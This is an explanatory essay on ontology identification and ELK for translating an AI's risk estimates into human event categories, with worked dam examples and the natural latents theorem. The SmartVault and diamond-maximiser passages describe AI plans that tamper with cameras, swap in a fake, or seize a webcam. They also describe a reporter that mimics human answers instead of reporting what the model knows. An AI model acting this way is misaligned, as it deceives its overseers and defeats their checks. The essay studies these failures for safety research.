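# Translating an AI's risk estimates into human event categories

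## Why an AI and a person may divide hazards differently

Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of an AI model's description of the world correspond to given human concepts. An ontology is the set of concepts and variables that a person or model uses to describe the world. The problem matters for risk assessment because people state risks in their own categories. The question "How likely is this to cause serious harm?" assumes human judgments about which outcomes are harmful and how serious they are. A model that learned to predict the world from data may sort outcomes differently and may still predict very well. Someone then has to translate the question into the model's categories before using the model to answer it, and a bad translation produces a confident probability for a different event from the one the person asked about.

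People now seriously ask AI systems such questions. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Start-ups also sell machine forecasts to companies that want to monitor risks (The Straits Times, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters still finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, though the margin was too small to distinguish from chance. Contests like these use questions that people wrote and can later settle, so a good score is only weak evidence of how good a model's answers are when nobody can check them.

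### World models, events and probabilities

Suppose a householder finds a damp patch on the cellar floor. The patch and the water meter reading are observations. The groundwater level outside and the condition of the pipes are latent variables, which the householder infers rather than observes directly. A world model connects observations to latent variables. It is a probability distribution over possible states of the world, with a rule for what an observer would see in each. In the householder's model, a burst pipe makes the meter turn even when every tap is shut, but rising groundwater does not. Checking the meter with the taps shut therefore shifts probability from one explanation to the other, even though nobody has seen the pipe or the groundwater.

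An event is a set of possible states of the world, and a probability always belongs to an event as some model describes it. Suppose a householder's model gives a 3% chance that groundwater will rise through the cellar floor in the coming year, a 2% chance of a burst pipe and a 1% chance of a backed-up drain, and treats the three as mutually exclusive. If any standing water counts as a flood, the probability that "the cellar floods" is 6%. Under an insurance policy that covers only burst pipes, it is 2%. The householder and the insurer can agree about everything in the house and still give different figures, because they use the same word for different sets of states. A listener who hears only "2%" cannot tell which set the speaker meant.

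The model also has to be able to express the event. A hydrologist might describe the same house with a single variable for the amount of water in the surrounding soil. A leaking water main and a wet winter both raise it. The householder's event "the main is leaking" then matches no set of the hydrologist's states, however accurately the hydrologist predicts damp cellars. This is an ontology mismatch, which means that a concept in one ontology has no simple equivalent in the other.

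We can ask a hydrologist how they divide hazards. We have less evidence of how a trained neural network does it, because training rewards correct predictions and doesn't label the intermediate quantities the network computes.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the difficulty with an imagined high-security building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. An AI operates the building's many sensors and actuators because they combine in ways too complicated for the owner to manage. One part of the AI, the predictor, models the world and forecasts observations. Given what the camera has shown so far and a candidate sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the sequence. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and the developers train another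 model to predict those judgements. A search procedure then evaluates many action sequences and executes one that scores well.

A video can end with the diamond on its pedestal because the diamond is safe, because the actions replaced it with a fake, or because they interfered with the camera while a robber carried off the real one. The people watching approve of all these videos equally, and nothing in the search favours the plan that protects the diamond.

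More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues think many independent sensors are a sensible precaution, but they don't rely on them because a sufficiently capable AI might find a way around any given set. They also think the situation is badly unstable if the owner must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

Once somebody has tampered with the camera, the picture no longer depends on what happens in the room, so the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast the picture correctly. Anyone can understand that the diamond has gone, however intricate the theft was, but the video does not show it. The proposal is therefore to add a reporter, a part of the system that answers human questions by reading the predictor's internal state. If the reporter answers "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the owner can reject the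 plan without understanding how the theft would have worked. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the general problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including what people cannot check.

The owner wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The owner may instead get a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would reach from the same observations. If a perfect fake is on the pedestal, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Training on human answers may produce either one, because the two agree wherever people judge correctly.

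A direct translator works between two ontologies, the owner's and the predictor's. The owner thinks of the diamond's whereabouts in a few broad options, such as inside the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. The predictor in Christiano and colleagues' example has a variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The translator can follow a simple procedure, going through the points to find the diamond and then checking which of the owner's options covers its position. "In a robber's pack" takes more work than "inside the vault" because the vault's walls stay put, whereas the translator must first find a robber and a pack among the points, and those are human concepts too.

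### The diamond maximiser

An older version of the problem also concerns diamonds. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, discusses a program with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The example uses diamond because it has a crisp definition (carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms). This avoids the vagueness of most things people care about, but it is still difficult to specify to the program what in the world counts as diamond.

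Arbital separates two sources of that difficulty. The programmers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since protons turned out to contain quarks, and quarks may turn out to contain something else. Or the programmers may know exactly what a diamond is but not where to find one in the program's model of its surroundings. A person with a risk question faces the second difficulty.

The article illustrates this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its sensory input. If that input comes from a webcam, each explanation is a program that forecasts the webcam's data. People can read the forecast because they know the webcam's format, but they cannot read anything else in the program. Even if one of these programs contains a model of the world that is accurate to the atom, there is no general rule for getting a count of diamonds from its inner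 workings. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds would not help either, because it could take control of the webcam and feed it pictures, and the SmartVault's owner has the same problem with a camera.

Programmers might try to fix the AI's ontology in advance. Suppose they know about atoms but not nuclei, and restrict the AI to hypotheses in which the world consists of indivisible atoms. Carbon is then a primitive of the model, and each carbon atom is represented as a token of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. The programmers can define the amount of diamond very clearly, as the number of type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 tokens.

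Then the agent finds evidence for nuclear physics. A person would use common sense to reinterpret "carbon" as any nucleus with six protons, but the agent cannot, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest one that still fits the data is a world of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent would then maximise diamond in the imagined world around that computer. What it would do to the actual world in the process is unknown. The agent lacks a way to carry its goal over from an old representation to a new one. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and offers no formula for it.

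Ordinary learning is enough to break the link between a human word and the variable that used to stand for it. A realistic system would keep something like a multi-level map, with wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, instead of modeling everything in atoms. As it learned, its most efficient way of representing a diamond would probably change well before it discovered any new particle.

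A finer ontology also exposes cases that people never had to settle under the old category. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as common carbon but has two more neutrons, so someone has to decide whether a diamond made with it counts as a diamond. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Even with all the facts about chimpanzee brains, people would still have to decide how much to care, so redrawing the category is partly a decision about values. "Serious harm" has far more borderline cases than carbon does, and a model's superior knowledge will not settle them because the question itself is underspecified.

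### How ARC narrowed the problem

The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty of the report as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues, who wrote the report, adopted the term "ontology identification" and acknowledged that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organisation, had been interested in the problem long before them.

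The version of the problem in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) is narrower than the diamond maximiser in several respects. The paper asks how to get answers out of a predictor trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, and leaves aside the agent whose goal must survive each new discovery. It reserves "ontology identification" for the special case in which the AI reasons with one probabilistic model, the human reasons with another, the two correspond in some way, and the main task is to work out how. In the case it analyses, both models are Bayes nets, networks of variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables with arrows leading into it. The wider ELK problem also includes predictors that do less orderly things, such as learning new methods of learning as they go.

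Christiano and colleagues admit that no real neural network is likely to be a tidy Bayes net. They argue that a sound method should work on the tidy case too, and that messiness is unlikely to make honest reporting easier. That seems right, so failure on Bayes nets counts against a method. But users would also want to know whether the method works on harder systems, and success on Bayes nets wouldn't test that. The researchers were unsure whether the Bayes net case made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

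"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sets borderline cases aside. It asks for a reporter that recognizes a clear theft, such as a thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running, but requires no answer in harder cases, such as someone replacing the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms one by one over many years. This restriction makes risk estimates clearer, because a reader can ask whether a reporter is plainly wrong about a collapsed bridge without first agreeing on every degree of damage. Somebody still has to decide what counts as "serious damage" before a probability of it means anything.

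### Three kinds of mismatch

An AI's model of the world might not line up with a person's because the AI works at a lower physical level. For example, it might reason about atoms where people reason about rigid bodies and fluids, or about vibrating strings where people use the standard model of particle physics. This is the textbook case, and it includes the diamond maximiser. Christiano and colleagues found it a useful mental picture but did not think it very likely, and they expected it to be comparatively mild if it did occur. Scientists are good at working out how new structures implement old ones, and suitable constraints on training should make the right translation relatively easy to pick out.

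An AI might also use higher-level abstractions that people lack. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a model that makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology, without reference to what any individual believes or prefers. Such a model might accurately forecast a bank run without any variable that represents a frightened depositor. Its forecasts could still be used to derive predictions about individuals, and it should be good at predicting what they will say. That skill creates a risk, because a reporter could use it to produce the answers people would give instead of translating the model's estimates. Christiano and colleagues did not say how likely they thought this case was.

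Christiano and colleagues were "by far most worried" about mismatches too messy to count as a higher or lower level of abstraction, in which a person might not recognise the AI's working parts as abstractions at all. Such mismatches are almost by definition hard to illustrate, but they suggested two examples, a model whose habits of reasoning are interwoven with its beliefs about particular things and a model that reasons directly from a mass of correlations with no hierarchy. Their evidence was limited, because researchers could recognise some structures inside the large language models of 2021 but could not make sense of many others. Christiano and colleagues allowed that such models might mostly use human concepts that people had not yet found.

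Their ranking of the three is therefore a judgement about future systems, and a reader may reasonably treat it as tentative. If it is correct, though, the examples of atoms and solid objects are misleadingly easy, because anyone can see roughly how to translate them and could notice a bad translation. When the AI's categories are a tangle of correlations, a person who asked for the probability of serious harm might get a plausible figure and have no easy way to tell whether it came from the model's forecast of the harm or from its forecast of what people would say.

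## Stating a human event in terms of the model's own states

We can judge whether a reported probability is faithful to an AI's model only if we have a definite number to compare it with. We can define that number with a little notation.

Let S be the set of possible states of the world as a person describes them. Each state is a whole history, so "the bridge falls next year" describes a set of states, just as "the bridge is standing today" does. The person's world model has a probability distribution P and a rule O about observations. The AI's world model has states S′, a distribution P′ and a rule O′. The two models have only the set of possible observations in common. For example, both receive the same video from a camera.

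The translation map c takes each AI state to the human state that describes the same situation. If the AI tracks small parts that drift together and apart while the person thinks in rigid objects, c groups the parts into objects. If the AI has its own taxonomy of plants, c sorts the plants into trees and everything else. We assume for now that a suitable map exists.

Now take a human event E, which is a subset of S, and some actual observations ω. Updating on ω means discarding every AI state that would have produced different observations and rescaling the rest so that their probabilities sum to 1. The model's own estimate of E is the total probability of the remaining states that c sends into E:

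P′(E | ω) = the sum of P′(s′ | ω) over all s′ for which c(s′) is in E.

The person contributes the event and the sorting of states to this formula, but not their own distribution P. A nervous owner and a complacent one who sort states the same way should therefore get the same answer.

The map c usually loses information. Suppose the AI models bacteria and the person has only the concept "Alice is sick". Then c discards the information about which bacteria live where, and the course of the illness looks like noise to the person. This doesn't make the probability that Alice is sick less accurate, because the AI already used its model of the bacteria to compute P′. But the person may still miss something important about the bacteria because they have no words to ask about them. Christiano and colleagues want correct answers to the questions people can ask, and accept that important things may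 be happening that nobody knows how to ask about.

Their report also works through a full calculation in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells end the step dead. The predictor models the world in terms of cells and these rules. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid, and they have learned to think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. They ask for the probability that an object will be at a given place and time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object, then adds up the probabilities of the histories that fit the observations and contain that pattern at the right place and time.

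The lookup is easy because the people who invented the example could see both descriptions. But even here, the inhabitants have a catch-all category, "active", for anything that grows and shrinks unpredictably, and it is less obvious which patterns of cells a translator should count as active.

### A dam with four possible conditions

For example, the owner of an old dam might ask an AI for the probability that "the dam is unsafe" at the end of the year. The AI's model distinguishes four conditions. After updating on today's gauge readings and inspection reports, it assigns them the probabilities below.

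| Condition at year's end | Probability | Unsafe, if silting does not count? | Unsafe, if silting counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.90 | No | No |
| Weakened inside, gauges normal | 0.06 | Yes | Yes |
| Weakened, with visible cracks | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Wall sound, but so silted that the dam cannot hold an ordinary flood; gauges normal | 0.03 | No | Yes |
| Model's own estimate of "unsafe" | | 0.07 | 0.10 |

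The owner has always used "unsafe" for weak walls and has never had to consider silt, which doesn't weaken the wall but takes up the room that flood water needs. The probability of "unsafe" is therefore 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.07 under a map that sends the silted condition to "safe", or 0.10 under one that sends it to "unsafe". The AI's beliefs about the dam are the same under both maps.

If the owner might mean either thing, giving each reading a weight of one half yields 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.085, which isn't the probability of any condition the dam could be in. The figures 0.07 and 0.10 express uncertainty about the world, which engineers could reduce by drilling into the wall or sounding the reservoir. The equal weights express uncertainty about what the owner means by a word, and those tests wouldn't resolve it.

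The problem is obvious when nothing about the dam itself is uncertain. Suppose a survey establishes that the wall is sound and the reservoir has silted up. The narrow reading gives 0 and the wide reading gives 1, so averaging them gives a "50% chance" that the dam is unsafe, although the only thing left to learn is what the owner meant, which the owner can say. If the survey had ruled out silting instead, both readings would give 0.07/0.97, or about 0.072, and the ambiguity would no longer affect the estimate.

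An average of 8.5% also hides the fact that the whole difference comes from silt. The owner could use this fact, because a silted reservoir needs dredging, while a weak wall needs repair. "Between 7% and 10%" is better than the average but slightly worse than "7%, or 10% if you count silting", since anyone used to margins of error will read the range as one.

In some situations, 0.085 would be the right number. Suppose an insurance policy pays out if "the dam is unsafe", and a court is equally likely to adopt either reading, whatever the dam's condition. The ruling is then a future event, and the insurer's probability of having to pay is 0.085. An owner who wants to know about the dam itself has a question that doesn't depend on a ruling, so 0.085 is not the right number for them.

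### Choosing the wording

The owner could avoid the ambiguity by asking a more precise question. "The wall is weaker than its design strength on 31 December" excludes silting, and the estimate is 0.07. But the owner presumably asked because people live downstream, and water that comes over the top of a sound wall will flood their houses too. "The dam could not hold an ordinary flood on 31 December" is closer to that worry, though someone would have to define an ordinary flood. If a weakened wall would also fail to hold one, the estimate is 0.10. A more precise wording can easily miss the reason for asking, so it is often safer to ask about several precise events than to use one of them to stand for "unsafe".

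Christiano and colleagues also suggest handling an unclear category by asking how the object came about. Their example is an AI that has to put a strawberry on a plate, starting from nothing. It is unclear whether the result is a strawberry, because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count, but its history is much clearer. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything strange. An object that the AI built atom by atom did not grow on a plant, whatever one decides to call it. The same approach works for a chair that someone secretly replaces, piece by piece, between 7:05 and 7:06. People can argue about whether it is still the same chair, but "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" is plainly false.

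For the dam, the corresponding question is whether the gauges read normal because the wall is strong. The probability that they read normal despite a weak wall is 0.06, however one classifies silt. Asking about causes is a good way to expose misleading appearances, but it doesn't help set a threshold, such as how much silt is too much, so the owner would still have to ask about silt separately.

People can also define the event by what they can observe or by the underlying facts they care about. "Inspectors find visible cracks by year's end" has a probability of about 0.01, assuming that they look and that cracks appear only in the third condition. Anyone can check the answer in January, and checking many such answers would show whether the AI's estimates are reliable. But this wording leaves out nine tenths of the risk under the wide reading of "unsafe".

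The gap gets worse when the AI is choosing actions, because an action can satisfy an observable criterion while the hidden condition is bad, as could happen with the SmartVault's video. A question about the hidden condition excludes such cases, but nobody can check the answer by looking. A reasonable compromise is to define the event by an expensive inspection, such as "engineers who drained the reservoir and drilled into the wall would find it below design strength". Inspecting only a few dams this way would make the question testable, and the wording still refers to the wall itself.

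Unlike the dam question, many questions about the worst outcomes have no date, because what makes those outcomes so bad is that they last. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys possible definitions of one such event. She discusses whether to define it ex post, roughly by how things turn out, or ex ante, by the prospects at the time. An ex ante definition could refer to a loss of expected value or of potential, and she also asks what kind of probabilities a definition based on expected value should use.

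An event such as "humanity's expected future becomes much worse" is hard to translate because its definition already contains a probability, and the asker has to say whose. The histories that include such a loss under a person's P may differ from those that include it under the AI's P′, so the two may define different events even before anyone adds up the histories' probabilities.

If the event has a fixed date, as in "fewer than a million people are alive on 1 January 2100", one can check it against any history that runs that far. This wording will count a disaster from which people later recover, and it will miss a slow decline that still has decades to run in 2100. Whoever asks the question can see these faults and add a second question with a later date.

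### Concepts in unfamiliar states

Asking the owner settles the question about silt. But an AI may also give some probability to states that no person has ever considered, and it isn't obvious that the existing meaning of a word like "unsafe" or "healthy" determines whether it applies to them. If it doesn't, c has no correct value for a reporter to learn in those states.

Some researchers who responded to the Alignment Research Center's report tried to show that this is a serious obstacle. They imagined an automatic method that takes human answers to easy cases and returns a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. Because every "yes" is correct, one can add the new cases to the training data, run the method again, and combine the successive reporters without introducing a false "yes". If someone can always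 find a predictor whose internal workings contain the information for the next round, the process stops only when it has answered every case correctly. Repeating a method that safely generalises a little would then produce a machine that can apply "diamond" or "healthy" correctly in any situation.

They found that hard to believe, because people extend their concepts according to their purposes. Suppose surgery turned a pet dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ would work, but the dog's molecules would have the wrong handedness for any food on Earth, and it would starve. Is the dog healthy? A mirror-image diamond is just as good as the original, and nobody minds if a surgeon moves or rotates the dog. A system would seem to need some representation of what people want from dogs and diamonds to treat reflection as important for the dog but not for the diamond. The training data contained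 only answers to factual questions, so it is hard to see where that representation would have come from. The researchers acknowledged that they had no formal proof of impossibility and had not shown that the repeated process would converge.

Others replied that the argument starts with a collection of cases in which the question has an objective answer, but draws its worrying conclusion about cases in which the question no longer has a clear meaning. The assumption that a suitable predictor can always be found becomes more demanding as the collection grows. If the collection includes cases with no definite answer, there was never much reason to grant that assumption.

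Another reply was that a concept need not cover every state. The reporter could answer some hard but clear cases and answer "ambiguous" for the rest. A planner meant to keep a diamond safe could then be limited to plans under which the diamond is clearly safe, without anyone deciding whether a disassembled and rebuilt diamond counts. The original researchers responded that knowing when to answer "ambiguous" is a judgement about what matters. For example, someone who had never heard of molecular handedness would think a dog with mirror-image molecules was in perfect health and see no reason to call the case ambiguous.

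There may not even be a single condition of "knowing all the facts" in which a person would give the right answer, because how people learn the facts, and in what order, can change their verdict. One response is to accept any answer that a person could defensibly reach after some fair presentation of the facts. Christiano and colleagues also argue that if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so an AI that keeps people clearly safe never has to settle borderline cases.

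The second reply seems right for risk estimates, and the dam example shows how to use it. If c leaves some states unassigned, the states that clearly belong to the event give a lower figure, here 0.07, and adding the unassigned states gives an upper figure, 0.10. The difference is the probability that the AI gives to the disputed states. An estimate for a vague concept can therefore be useful as long as the disputed states have little probability. If they had a probability of 0.5, the figures would be nearly useless, and the asker would need a different question.

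Even after the replies, the mirror-image dog still shows that whoever writes down the map may not recognize a disputed state as disputed. An owner who had never thought about silt might have said that a dam is safe whenever its wall is sound. Then c would have assigned the silted condition to "safe", and the estimate would have been 0.07 with no range. So the range covers only the ambiguities that somebody has noticed. Asking about plain consequences gives some protection. "Will the dog be able to eat food from Earth?" reveals the problem even to someone who knows no chemistry, and "Will water run over the top of the dam in an ordinary flood?" does the same for the silted dam.

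### Catastrophes without precedent

Even with an agreed event and an agreed map, the answer depends on P′. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, calls a probability canonical if it is stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The probability that a large asteroid will strike the Earth qualifies, because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it and lead astronomers towards similar figures. The essay argues that the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI does not qualify, even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power.

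Suppose that one family of models gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01. One analyst starts with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the two families, and a second analyst starts with the reverse. Their overall probabilities are 0.722 and 0.188. If both families predict everything seen so far equally well, applying Bayes' rule leaves each analyst's weights unchanged. A single observation a hundred times more likely under the second family would lower the overall probabilities to about 0.044 and 0.012. According to the essay, the record of AI development contains no such observation, because stories that end in disaster and stories that end well fit it about equally.

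The starting weights come from the analyst's concepts. The essay treats a framework as a programming language for writing models of the world, and an ideal reasoner gives less weight to a model that takes longer to write. A disaster that is easy to describe in one language may need a long description in another. Averaging over many moderate models may not steady the result, the essay argues, because changing the language can make the whole high-risk group simple and the whole low-risk group complicated, or the reverse. The length of the program that translates one language into the other limits the disagreement, but the limit is loose for very different languages.

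New evidence can also move the two analysts' estimates in opposite directions. Suppose a new AI model turns out to be very good at finding unknown security holes. One analyst concludes that capabilities are growing faster than the ability to control them, and raises the risk estimate. The other expects the news to prompt regulators to act, and lowers it. If enough of the evidence is like this, the gap between their estimates fluctuates and may never shrink overall.

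The essay's other argument concerns events such as "permanent loss of humanity's potential". Estimating the probability of such an event by simulation requires a program that examines a simulated future and returns yes or no. A loss is permanent if there is a time after which recovery never happens. No finite stretch of history can establish that, since recovery might come one step later, and a program that must eventually stop can only read a finite stretch. It will therefore misclassify some futures. The essay also derives a minimum for the error. Each halving of the error requires one extra bit of definition, which no computation can generate and no data can supply. The person who writes the definition has to choose these bits, and two people may well choose differently.

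In the comments, a reader objected with the example of a planet that no meteor has ever struck. If its inhabitants see a moon-sized object heading straight for them, they can work out what will happen from physics and geology. The reader thought AI was similar, because arguments about AI risk rely on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and everyday evidence bears on all of these. The author answered that the meteor is unprecedented but its mechanism is familiar, whereas people disagree about which mechanism is at work in AI, so more evidence helps only if it distinguishes between the candidates. Even someone who could predict the position of every atom in some future year would have to decide whether that arrangement counted as doom.

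The reader's argument about evidence is stronger than the author's. The assumption that the record fits both families equally well is often false. The author claims that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the starting weights unchanged. But a model that puts the risk at 1% a year implies only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of a thousand years without a catastrophe, so such a record would be very strong evidence against it. The claim holds only for models in which the disaster can be postponed indefinitely and nothing unusual is predicted in the meantime. The difficulty is real over the next few years, though, because two careful analysts could look at the same short record and still disagree widely.

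The author's last answer about the event is correct, for the same reason as with the silted dam. But the essay concludes more from the theorem about permanence than the theorem proves. The theorem sets a minimum error, which can be tiny. Adding 100 bits to a definition, about a dozen typed characters, lowers this minimum by a factor of roughly 10³⁰, though the actual error of any given definition may be far higher. The theorem also does not apply to an event with a fixed date, because a finite history settles whether it happened.

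It is still possible to work out a model's own estimate. Once the observations, the map and the event are fixed, an AI has one such number, though the essay gives a reason to expect that another AI might have a different one. Two AIs' reports can differ because their users define the event differently, because the AIs disagree about the world, or both. Suppose a second AI gives the weakened conditions a total of 0.10 and silting 0.03, and its users count silting as unsafe. It reports 0.13, while the first AI, on the narrow reading, reports 0.07. Half of the 0.06 difference comes from the definition and would vanish if both sets of users agreed on one. The other half is a real disagreement about how likely the wall is to be weak.

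For that half, the essay's author recommends that rival camps agree in advance on observable precursors of a catastrophe and on whether each one should raise or lower the estimate. One suggested precursor is an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing resources on its own. With a date attached, such a precursor would also be easier to translate than "doom", because both camps would recognise most instances of it.

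## Checking whether a concept has a counterpart in the other ontology

The model's own estimate depends on a translation map c, which can exist only if the AI's states differ between cases where the human term applies and cases where it doesn't. The hydrologist's model did not meet this condition for "the main is leaking". With a trained network, it would help to know in advance which human concepts any good model of the same surroundings must contain in some form.

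*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem that partly answers the question of when a concept in one model is certain to have a counterpart in another. The paper starts from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, that two models can make identical predictions about everything observable and still have completely different inner workings. Good predictions therefore don't show that a model has any particular concept. Yet people do understand one another, and babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies had mostly picked out the possible meanings before they heard the words.

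### The natural latents theorem

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same surroundings. They agree to divide some of their observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as what happened in two different places, and they assign the same probability to every combination of values. But they may explain these observations with different latent variables. Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers. She wants this to hold for any latent Bob might use that fully accounts for the dependence between X₁ and X₂. If Alice is the person with a risk question and Bob is the AI, this function is part of the map c.

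The theorem uses two conditions, mediation and redundancy. A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if someone who knows Λ can learn nothing more about one part from the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The early rolls of a loaded die help predict the later ones, but only because they give information about the loading. Anyone who already knows the loading can ignore the early rolls, so the loading mediates between the rolls.

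A latent Λ is redundant if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own, meaning that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bike in a photograph, which different small patches of the picture each show. They call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent.

For any redundant variable R and any mediator M, fixing the value of M makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal R, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither can vary. If R could still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, for instance, independence would give f₁(X₁) = 0 and f₂(X₂) = 1 a quarter of the time, which is impossible because both equal R. R therefore has only one possible value once M is fixed, so it is a function of M.

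Alice's natural latent is a function of Bob's latent because hers is redundant and his is a mediator. If Bob's latent is also natural, the same argument works in the other direction, and the two latents carry the same information under different labels. Wentworth and Lorell require the latents in both models to mediate, but showing that Alice's is a function of Bob's uses only the redundancy of hers. So the concept in a risk question only has to be readable from each part of the observations, and doesn't have to explain everything that connects them.

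Alice cannot get the same guarantee from a weaker condition. Bob may use any mediator as his latent, and X₁ is a mediator because, once it is known, it gives no further information about X₂. If Bob uses X₁, Alice can recover her latent from his only if hers is a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

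A real AI is unlikely to be that Bob, so a concept that fails the condition may well have a counterpart in the trained model. But the theorem gives no reason to rely on this.

### Temperature and a biased coin

Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. In a container of gas at equilibrium, someone can measure the temperature very precisely from any small chunk that still contains a great many molecules, so temperature satisfies redundancy. It also satisfies mediation, because the molecules move chaotically and someone who already knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about one chunk by examining a distant one. Any other model that explains the connection between distant chunks must therefore contain something from which one can work out the temperature, however strange its variables look.

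Both conditions hold only approximately here, which the theorem allows for. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by at most ε_med and redundancy by at most ε_red, someone who knows the mediator has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable.

The worked example is a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same for another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly and ε_med is 0. The median is nearly redundant because the two batches almost always have the same one.

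The exceptions are coins that are close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips estimates the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch predicts the first poorly only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That has a probability of about 0.06, and in those cases roughly one bit of uncertainty remains, which suggests an error of 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias is then uncertain about Carol's median by at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This equals the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question when one answer has a probability of 98.4%.

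The proven bound on the error grows with the number of parts we divide the observations into. For example, 1,000 rolls of a loaded die give a poor bound if we treat each roll as a separate observation, and a much better one if we treat them as two batches of 500.

### Where the guarantee stops

The assumption that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions is hard to satisfy for risk questions. People consult an AI because it predicts some things better than they do, and on those things its predictions differ from theirs. The agreement only has to cover X₁ and X₂, so a person could choose observations that they and the AI predict equally well. But then the theorem would apply mostly to familiar situations, where the person needs the least help.

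Both sides must also divide the observations in the same way, and the AI's latent must account for the whole connection between the parts. A single variable inside a neural network may account for only a fraction of that connection. The observations may also have no natural latent, since an exact one exists only when a strict constraint links the two parts and they are otherwise independent.

Even when every condition holds, the theorem shows only that a translation exists, not how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which latents. The proof also doesn't limit the size of the function from the AI's latent to the human concept, so that function could be very complicated. A developer who knows that the network must represent temperature somewhere still has to locate that representation and learn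 how to read it.

### Hidden weakness in the dam

For a risk question, the theorem suggests checking whether separate parts of the shared observations would each reveal the hazard. This is an inference from Wentworth and Lorell's result, since they do not discuss hazards.

Suppose the shared observations are the dam's gauge readings and what inspectors can see of the wall at the end of the year, and the concept is "the wall is weak", which has a probability of 0.07. Visible cracks would reveal the weakness, but a wall that is weak inside and has normal gauge readings, which has a probability of 0.06, looks the same as a sound one. The uncertainty about whether the wall is weak is 0.37 bits before anyone looks, and still 0.33 bits on average after all the observations are made. Redundancy requires each part of the observations to determine on its own whether the wall is weak. Even all of them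 together do not, so the concept fails this requirement however the observations are divided.

The guarantee therefore fails for the hazard that matters most to the people downstream. An AI that represented all dams without cracks as the same would forecast the gauges and inspections just as well as an AI that distinguished sound dams from those with hidden weaknesses. Training that rewarded only those forecasts would not have pushed the AI to make this distinction, and a reporter cannot extract information that the model does not represent. The AI might still represent hidden weakness, perhaps because it learned about concrete from engineering textbooks or from dams that failed, but the owner would need separate evidence that it does.

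More measurements could restore the guarantee. If engineers drill into the left and right halves of the wall, and each test has an independent 1% chance of giving the wrong verdict, then one test alone reduces the uncertainty about the wall's condition to about 0.05 bits. If the AI and the owner also agree on how likely each pair of results is, anything in the AI's model that explains why the two tests usually agree must determine the wall's condition to within about 0.10 bits. The AI must have learned to forecast results of this kind, because otherwise it wouldn't need a variable that explains them, but the tests don't have to take place at this particular dam before the owner asks the question.

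Drilling would not help with a fault confined to one spot, because a hole anywhere else would miss it. Redundancy would fail again too. It is safer to ask about a hazard that leaves traces in several places than about one that leaves a trace in one place or none.

### Chess concepts that people lacked

An AI may also have concepts with no human counterpart, and people can't ask for the probability of an event they can't think of. The best evidence that such concepts exist comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself.

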